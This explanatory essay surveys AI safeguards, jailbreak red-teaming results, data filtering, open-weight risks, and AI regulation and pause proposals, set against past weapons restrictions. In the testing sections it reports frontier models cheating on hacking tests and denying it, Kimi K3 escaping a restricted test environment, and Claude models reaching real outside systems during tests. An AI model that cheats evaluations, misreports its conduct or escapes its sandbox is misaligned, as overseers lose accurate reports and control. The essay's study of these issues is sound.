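The fines will probably influence large AI companies most, because they have offices in Europe, plenty of turnover to lose and engineers who can build filters. A small site run from abroad that offers only nudification cannot comply without closing, and European authorities may struggle to find its owner. The ban is therefore likely to be hardest to enforce against such sites, even though the part that covers them is the clearest and allows no safeguard defence.

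Critics disagree about whether the law reaches too far or not far enough. Writing for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch in April, before legislators settled the final text, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported a ban in *Addition to the AI Act* but wanted it to spare legitimate uses. The law's exceptions for consent, medicine and harmless edits meet at least part of that concern. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites, which send visitors to the apps without running any AI themselves. They also want app stores, payment firms, web hosts and domain registrars to be required to check whom they serve.

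Targeting those companies makes sense because there are far fewer of them than there are nudification sites, and most have addresses in countries that enforce the law. The Commission made a start on 2 December under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, by asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to stop nudification apps from spreading through their services. A site can operate without an app store, but making money would be harder without search results or card payments.

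## How AI safeguards work and how they are tested

The EU's rule on sexual images lets a general image model stay on the market if its safeguards are good enough. Developers use similar safeguards to stop language models from helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The best models are already very good at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated computer networks for them to attack. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the hardest network AISI had built.

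A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, screen its inputs and outputs, leave dangerous material out of its training data, or restrict who may use it. A developer that publishes the model for anyone to download gives up most of that control, and can only try to make the safeguards hard to remove by retraining.

### Teaching a model to refuse

A language model first learns from a huge amount of text, and the developer then trains it on examples of good answers. Refusal training adds examples in which a user asks for something dangerous and the model declines. After enough examples, the model also declines similar requests it has not seen before. The method adds little work because developers already train their models on example answers, but the trained model may also refuse a student's harmless question about viruses.

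Refusal training works best against direct requests and much less well against jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get past a model's safeguards. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a Claude model from their employer, the American company Anthropic, on a large set of automated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. With no protection beyond its own training, the model refused only 14% of them. Every item in the set was an attempt to defeat that training, so the figure does not measure how often the model refuses dangerous requests in general.

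### Screening requests and answers

A developer can also put a second program, called a classifier, between the user and the model. Anthropic's classifiers are language models trained only to tell harmful content from harmless. Staff first write a "constitution", a list of what is allowed and what is not. The constitution for chemical weapons allows the model to explain high-school chemistry but not to help anyone buy or purify restricted chemicals. Another model, without safeguards, writes example requests and answers for each category. Software then rewords and translates the examples and adds known types of jailbreak, and the classifier learns from the results. If a new danger appears, staff can change the list and generate new examples.

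In the 2025 system, one classifier checks the request. Another checks the answer as the model writes it, and after each word or part of a word it estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. A lower threshold stops more attackers but also interrupts more innocent users.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered them up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. This meant one method that worked on nearly all of ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers worried most about universal jailbreaks because a novice building a weapon needs help with many steps and cannot tell whether the answers are right.

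The researchers estimate that the testers spent more than 3,000 hours on this. None of them got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, and none got more than six answers about as detailed as an unprotected model's. That is a good result against universal jailbreaks, but six detailed answers could still help somebody who already knows part of the process.

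The early version also refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version stopped more than 95% of the automated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for refusal training alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. However, the 405 testers had attacked the early version, so the study did not show that the improved version could withstand thousands of hours of human effort.

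### 1.7 million attempts

A second Anthropic study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), tested that more directly by having people attack four systems, each of which refused fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary requests. The first used separate classifiers for requests and answers, as in 2025. The second used a single classifier that reads each answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless by itself. The third added a first classifier that needs less computing and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. In the fourth, the first check reads the protected model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra computing because the model has already produced that activity.

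In the table, a breach counts as serious if a single method got answers to at least six of eight weapons questions, with half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | Serious breaches | Breaches per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
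| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Check of internal activity, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last system needs less than a twentieth of the computing that the first did, and this reduction is fairly certain. It refuses about 500 of every million ordinary requests, most of them presumably from people who mean no harm.

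The gain in security is less certain, because one breach is too few to estimate the rate accurately. If the last system had been as weak as the first, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 breaches on average, with about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards between tests, and the systems protected different Claude models.

The choice of testers mattered too. None of the paid testers found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts working outside the reward programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The study reports no universal jailbreak for the fourth system, which was tested for about 1,700 hours.

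An attacker who gets past a model's safeguards may still get worse answers than an honest user does. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 49% under one kind of attack and 32% under another. Cunningham and colleagues warn that other attacks may reduce the model's abilities less.

These results come from a company testing its own product. The research organisation FAR.AI compared four developers' models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an attacker could break the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, but those of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. Attackers can choose which model to use, so one company's strong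 classifiers do little to protect the public while an equally capable model is easy to break.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Refusal training and classifiers leave dangerous knowledge inside the model, whereas data filtering is meant to stop the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons.

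The filter first searched each document for a list of biological terms. From the documents containing at least two of the terms, a small classifier then selected which to remove. Together, the two steps used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, which was about 8% of the total.

The researchers measured the filter's effect with questions about biology that is related to weapons work but harmless in itself. On the harder of two question formats, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in other subjects did not fall, though a vaccine researcher might well find some of the removed material useful.

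The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using about 300 million words and word fragments of relevant scientific text. The filtering was still effective after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier protections, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred. But the retraining took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and a well-funded attacker could do much more retraining.

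Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it or that it finds with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model adds less then, since the person could have searched for the information too. They also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping this would make a model harder to retrain than filtering alone did. It did not clearly help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the weapons-related questions.

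The models in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Some current open models have about 400 times as many. The questions tested factual knowledge, but making a weapon also takes practical skill.

### A hacking score of 81%

A much larger test of filtering came in October 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. During development, Moonshot found that the model was getting better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to train it to do so. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage, where the model learns by attempting tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming exercises.

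Moonshot then compared versions of the model trained with and without this material. Each had three attempts to write a working attack on recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the filtered version on 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, succeeded on 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

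The filter doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. It probably worked less well than the biology filter because hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The company also built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, according to its announcement on the Kimi website, so the model started with whatever K3 had already learned.

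Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid extending what freely available models could do. It argued that open models also help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Moonshot reported that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same tasks. The filtered model stayed below that score, while the unfiltered one would have set a new record for open models, so the filter achieved something by Moonshot's standard. But the test is internal to Moonshot, so outsiders cannot repeat it. A model that succeeds on four out of five tasks is also a powerful tool for an attacker, regardless of what other models can do.

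### Limiting access to vetted users

A developer can also reserve a model's most dangerous abilities for people it has vetted. Applicants show who they are, where they work and why they need access, and everyone else gets a restricted version. A vaccine laboratory could then get help that a classifier would otherwise block. O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining this with data filtering. The model would be trained without information on dangerous biology, but trusted users could connect it to a database containing the missing information.

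Vetting takes staff time and is likely to shut out some honest researchers who lack a well-known employer. It fails if a vetted person has bad intentions or somebody steals a vetted person's account. Testers cannot easily measure how often this happens, because they would have to pose as dishonest applicants or wait for a real one.

Trustworthy users can also cause harm by mistake. Specialists testing how well a model can hack usually switch off its safeguards against hacking to see its full ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

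Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test records. That search missed a set of records, and staff found the fourth case only while collecting material for outside reviewers. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

Classifiers and vetting work only while the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model's parameters, or weights, can run the model privately. They can leave out the classifiers, which are separate programs, and retrain the model to stop refusing. The only protection left is whatever the developer managed to build into the weights.

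Researchers have tried to make that protection resistant to retraining. One method, circuit breaking, adjusts a finished model to scramble its internal processing when a harmful topic comes up. It takes few resources and hardly affects the model's other abilities. But O'Brien and colleagues found that it quickly stopped working after retraining, even on harmless encyclopaedia text, so a company adapting the model for its own use could remove the protection by accident. Combining circuit breaking with data filtering worked better than either alone, but none of the defences withstood a combination of attacks.

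Kimi K3 had weak safeguards even before anyone modified it. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together in July 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 helped develop attacks and carry out offensive operations "without pushback". It was much less capable than the best American models, scoring 32% on a test using 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser, compared with their average of 76%, according to Forkast. The two bodies published their findings on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights four days later.

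A developer that finds a fault in a closed model can fix it or withdraw the model the same day. If the model is open, the developer can publish a corrected version and remove the old files from its website, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers and usually cannot see how people use them. Those copies also remain exposed to attacks that researchers discover later, so a model that resists retraining in 2026 may not resist it in 2028.

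Released model weights last longer than the mines that governments called persistent. A mine's parts eventually decay and deminers can destroy it, while anyone can copy weights perfectly at almost no cost. The danger may still fade in some areas. An old model's knowledge of software flaws becomes less useful as companies fix those flaws, but instructions for growing a virus do not go out of date in the same way.

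Open weights have benefits, including for safety research. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study how filtering works. But a developer has to weigh the benefits against the dangers before release, and cannot reverse the decision if it turns out to be wrong.

### Accidents and attackers

Mines mostly fail by accident, for example because a battery is weak or the ground is soft. Whether anyone wants a mine to fail doesn't affect how it behaves, so engineers can test thousands of mines and count the failures.

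AI safeguards can fail by accident too. In the 2025 test, one participant's apparent universal jailbreak was caused by a programming error that let through a short stretch of text after the classifier had flagged it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's safety reporting, describes a more serious accident. Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and raised its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon, though not above "low". A missing classifier may leave no sign until somebody checks, unlike a dud, which deminers can at least see on the ground.

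Most of the concern, however, is about people who look for failures on purpose. Even a very small chance of success grows with repetition. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to the breach rates that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their first and last systems.

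| Number of attempts | First system (p = 0.0000187) | Last system (p = 0.0000051) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 17% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 85% | 40% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 99% |

On these figures, an attacker would need about 37,000 attempts for an even chance of success against the first system and 137,000 against the last. Beating the better safeguard takes nearly four times as many attempts, but the safeguard does not rule out success, and a popular AI service handles far more than a million requests a day.

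Real attempts are not independent, so these percentages are only a rough guide. If testers record one success in 10,000 attempts, every attempt may have had the same small chance of success, or one may have used a method that always works while the rest used methods that never do. In the second case, anyone who learns the working method can get through until the developer fixes the fault. Attackers also learn from their failures, so a skilled person's thousandth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than their first.

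Other kinds of dependence between attempts help the developer, and the formula would then overstate the danger. Many attempts repeat the same idea, so if one fails, the rest probably will too. The developer of a closed service can also notice a user who keeps probing it and close the account. The formula fits an open-weight model even less well, because an attacker can practise on a private copy for as long as necessary without the developer seeing.

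For the same reason, a failure rate means less for an AI safeguard than for a mine. Testing 67,000 mines supports a claim about similar mines in similar conditions, whereas a test of 198,000 attempted jailbreaks measures what those testers achieved with their skills, tools and rewards. The cost of a successful attack, which FAR.AI estimated, is probably a more useful measure, although that cost will fall when somebody publishes a cheaper method.

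### When models cheat on their tests

Unlike a mine, an AI model may look for a shortcut to pass its test. In July 2026, AISI reported on whether five leading models cheated on hacking tasks. All five did, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The following month, Kimi K3 drew criticism for escaping from a restricted test environment to find the answers online.

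Cheating makes the results hard to interpret. A model that finds the answers online may get a higher hacking score than its skill warrants, so a developer could overestimate the danger. But breaking out of a test environment is itself a kind of hacking, and a model that misreports what it did is a poor source on its own safety. So testers have to read the records of what the model did, which takes much longer than adding up a score.

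### METR's review of Anthropic

Safeguards against misuse address danger that comes from the user. Developers also worry about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. They try to prevent it through training, and to limit the damage by monitoring the model and restricting which systems it can reach.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses this danger for the company's own models. It argues that the models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm unnoticed, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe in most cases. Anthropic is less confident about a model with hidden bad aims in every situation, and calls catastrophic harm from it only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in its previous report.

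METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this assessment in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

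Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during that process. If the reviewers are right, the main protection against these models will weaken as the models become more capable, unless training and monitoring improve fast enough to replace it.

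## Restricting advanced AI: required safeguards or a prohibition

Because AI models are becoming more capable, some people want developers to continue only while their safeguards keep pace. Others want governments to forbid part of the work until someone can show it is safe.

### Promises that companies write themselves

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on the safeguards it must have in place before it builds or releases stronger models. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. A typical framework names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. Staff test each new model, and if it reaches the threshold, the company must add the safeguards listed for that level before release. These may include stronger classifiers or better protection against theft of the model's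 weights.

The company sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests, decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and can rewrite the policy. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors continued. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The Pentagon was similarly free to change its 1% limit on duds, and did so when the limit became inconvenient.

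Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. In a securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of anything it had observed in current models. Acting on expectations is cautious because it leaves time to build safeguards. But outsiders cannot measure a company's expectations, so they have to trust it to say when it has met the threshold.

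Reaching the threshold did not stop development. Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using its most advanced models to improve future ones (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). Amodei presented these measures as voluntary first steps towards a law he wanted, so the threshold may not have required them.

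### What the law requires

Several laws now make such promises legally binding. Most apply to models trained with more than a set number of operations (additions and multiplications).

| Rule | Models or developers covered | Main duties | Who judges the safeguards | If they fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Mainly models above 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce severe risks, and report to the EU's AI Office | The developer first, then the AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and possible withdrawal of the model |
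| California's SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | The developer | Fines of up to $1 million per violation, but no power to block a model |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as in California | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | The developer, with a new state office overseeing it | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
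| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Leading developers and their most capable models | Periodic checks by outside evaluators | The evaluators, the Commerce Department and a court | The government can block a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but signing is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the binding AI Act. A signatory must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and may not release a model whose risk exceeds that level.

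Under California's law, a developer can be fined for ignoring its own framework, but a developer that sets weak standards breaks no rule by following them. The 1996 mine protocol would have worked the same way if it had let each manufacturer choose a failure rate and punished only those that exceeded it. New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill that would have forbidden the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that prohibition.

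Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would give the federal government a narrow power to block models. It could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

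The word "imminent" makes this power hard to use. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous as soon as the public has it, but officials might not be able to show that anyone was about to use it that way. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that officials would have to convince a court, and that evaluators would not need a licence. Developers could also pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This condition helps, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract still has a reason to please the client.

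In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judges Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before Congress, and thinks the draft could make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they are now. Anthropic answered that the draft contained proposals it had openly advocated since June, but agreed to rewrite a clause that would have overridden some state laws. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that federal law should mainly set minimum requirements and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

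### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei now wants more than the draft bill contained. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can catch up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and slower progress overall. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), the speed limit would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself waits 14 days.

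Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the industry should not police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow. A leading company does stand to gain from a slower race. The United States likewise promoted mine standards in 1996 that its own mines already met. But a proposal that benefits its author can still be good, and embedded evaluators would at least give outsiders a view they now lack. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports keeping state laws and companies' liability for harm, but considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

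Britain wants an international version. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would have four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly
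- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these expressly forbids any kind of development, so the compact belongs with the safeguards approach. But the first guardrail would be very hard to meet if taken literally. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham the day before his announcement that there were "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The institute also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work for more capable systems. If the institute is right, no developer of such systems can yet show that it meets the guardrail. Governments would then have to treat the guardrail as a goal or accept that it forbids those systems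 for now.

### What the prohibitions would forbid

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists and the public support building it. The statement is short and does not specify how anyone would recognise a banned project or check that it had stopped.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, proposes limits on particular uses and behaviours of AI. Examples include giving AI control over nuclear weapons, and systems that copy themselves without permission or that people cannot shut down. More than 200 prominent people and many organisations asked governments to agree on such limits, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Governments had not reached an agreement by early December. Some of the red lines resemble the ban on blinding lasers, because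 they would forbid something few governments openly want. Others depend on how a model behaves, so inspectors would face the testing problems that already affect AI safeguards.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, wrote the most detailed plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one with as much computation as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about four times the limit.

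The plan relies on control of AI chips, the specialised processors that train large models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. If each of those 16 chips performed 10^15 useful operations a second, they would take two years to reach the banned level and about a week to reach the level that needs approval. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers, and inspectors would have physical access to the facilities.

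The agreement would also restrict research on better training methods, because better methods let developers achieve more with fewer chips. Inspectors would interview researchers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. If a country broke the rules, other countries would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could eventually act to disrupt its project. The restrictions might last for decades.

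### Objections and replies

Amodei calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great and, in Amodei's view, developers can build it safely. MIRI's researchers partly accept the argument about rivals. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years, so they want worldwide enforcement. They concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government is currently worried enough to agree, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as sharing information.

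On the lost benefits, Scher and colleagues reply that current models would stay available and that the agreement would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars. That would preserve many existing uses but give up whatever more capable general models might do for medicine and science. The two sides disagree mainly about whether developers can make those models safe. Amodei expects that careful work can make the risks very small, whereas Scher and colleagues point out that companies still cannot reliably stop their models from lying to users or being jailbroken. Neither side can test its view on a superintelligence, since none exists.

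Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is clearer, since nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would require more intrusive monitoring. This is a strong argument for acting early, especially on open-weight models, which their developers cannot recall.

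Critics also worry that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. The plan acknowledges this risk but argues that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This argument is in tension with the plan's view that developers are not on track to align a superintelligence at all, so it works better for readers who are more optimistic about alignment.

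Some researchers hope a short pause would be enough because AI could work out how to keep AI under control. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems would be both skilled and trustworthy enough to do this, and regard the plan as a gamble.

### A line drawn at 10^26 operations

Scharre and Lamberth found that a restriction lasts longer if everyone can tell what it covers. Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, seems a suitable basis for a restriction because it is a number and developers know it before training starts. But it measures what a model can do only indirectly, and its weaknesses became much clearer in December 2026.

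Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said a threshold of 10^26 alone could therefore miss highly capable models, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had supported that threshold in California as a starting point, but since June it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects lowering the threshold to bring in more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors', because the company believes it trains more efficiently. This is some evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic supports only rules that burden others.

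The disclosure covers "most" models, so the strongest may have used more computing. A commenter made this point in reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which argued that the news was bad for any agreement that relies on monitoring compute. The disclosure weakens MIRI's limit less than California's, because MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations is a hundred times lower. But the computing needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. The MIRI plan cites an estimate that it falls to a third each year, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it falls to about a sixth. The table shows how long it would take, at each rate, for smaller training runs to match a model that needs 10^26 operations today.

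| Yearly gain in efficiency | Until 10^24 operations are enough | Until 10^22 operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |

At the faster rate, in about five years a training run too small to need approval under the MIRI plan could match the abilities of today's best models. A limit on compute therefore has to fall over time or come with limits on research. Limits on research are much harder to check, because a researcher can work out a new method on a whiteboard.

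A fixed threshold also catches many models that nobody is worried about. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that regulators must either cope with large numbers of models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it would let more of the efficient models through. For such reasons, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter, to select models for closer examination. Compute works reasonably well for that purpose, but a ban would need a more accurate test.

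OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested measuring pretraining loss instead, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, measured after the first stage of training. Developers would agree on a limit and not go past it until they could better understand and monitor their models. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in efficiency. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out the second stage, in which a model learns by attempting tasks. That stage can matter a lot. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

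Developers could also cheat on a limit on loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z". That model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would appear weaker than it is. They still support such a limit as one part of a wider set of rules.

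The cluster munitions treaty avoided a similar problem by combining five conditions that inspectors could check on a single shell. A definition of dangerous AI could likewise combine compute, loss, tests of ability and the share of research that AI performs. A combined definition would be harder to evade, but model design changes much faster than shell design, so somebody would have to keep updating it.

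### The weapons factors applied to AI

Several authors compare AI with weapons. Scharre and Lamberth use mines, gas and lasers to judge which limits on military AI might last, and the ICRC calls mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear and chemical weapons as precedents for restricting research. Others reject the comparison. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI has more in common with electricity or the combustion engine than with any weapon. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, call AI a "normal technology" and would rather make society resilient than stop the technology from spreading. None of them compares a mine's self-destruct timer with an AI safeguard, so what follows is an inference from the earlier weapons cases.

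Advanced AI's value to its owners makes required safeguards more likely than a ban. Companies and governments expect it to bring them money and military power, and owners of highly valued weapons have accepted only standards they could already meet. California's law fits this pattern because it mostly required what the leading companies were already doing. The EU's power to withdraw a model from the market goes further, but the Commission has not yet used it on a leading model.

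The answer is less certain when we consider who would be hurt. Developers have their own reasons to guard against stolen weights or a model that damages their systems, much as the United States had its own reasons to put coded locks on nuclear weapons. They have less reason to prevent a biological attack, whose victims would mostly be strangers. But if MIRI is right about superintelligence, a failure would kill the developers too, and they should want to stop without outside pressure. Several heads of AI companies have said that they take this danger seriously, yet they continue, partly because each expects the others to, a problem that a country did not face when deciding whether to put locks on its own bombs.

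Outsiders can check compliance with a ban on very large training runs more easily than the quality of safeguards, just as a new minefield was easier to spot than a high dud rate. A big data centre uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide. But the advantage is smaller for AI than for mines, because inspectors have to distinguish chips training a forbidden model from chips running a permitted one. They would also have to look well beyond the leading developers, which Epoch AI estimates together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

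The G20's consensus rule also favours safeguards over a ban, because the Manchester Compact can be no stricter than the most reluctant member allows. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. National laws don't require international consensus, and the EU needed only a majority vote to ban AI systems made for sexual deepfakes, but these laws bind only companies that want to do business where they apply.

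Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence have famous supporters, but unlike the campaigners against landmines, they have no victims whose photographs they can show. Many people also use AI every day and like it, whereas most had never used a mine. People may therefore be more readily disgusted by particular uses of AI, such as undressing people in photographs, than by capable models in general, though a serious accident could change this.

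For AI, there is still little field evidence of the kind that mattered for cluster munitions. AI has caused real incidents, such as the tests in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems, but no catastrophe. Supporters of safeguards can say the measures have worked so far, while opponents can say the measures have not yet been properly tested.

### Where AI differs from a weapon

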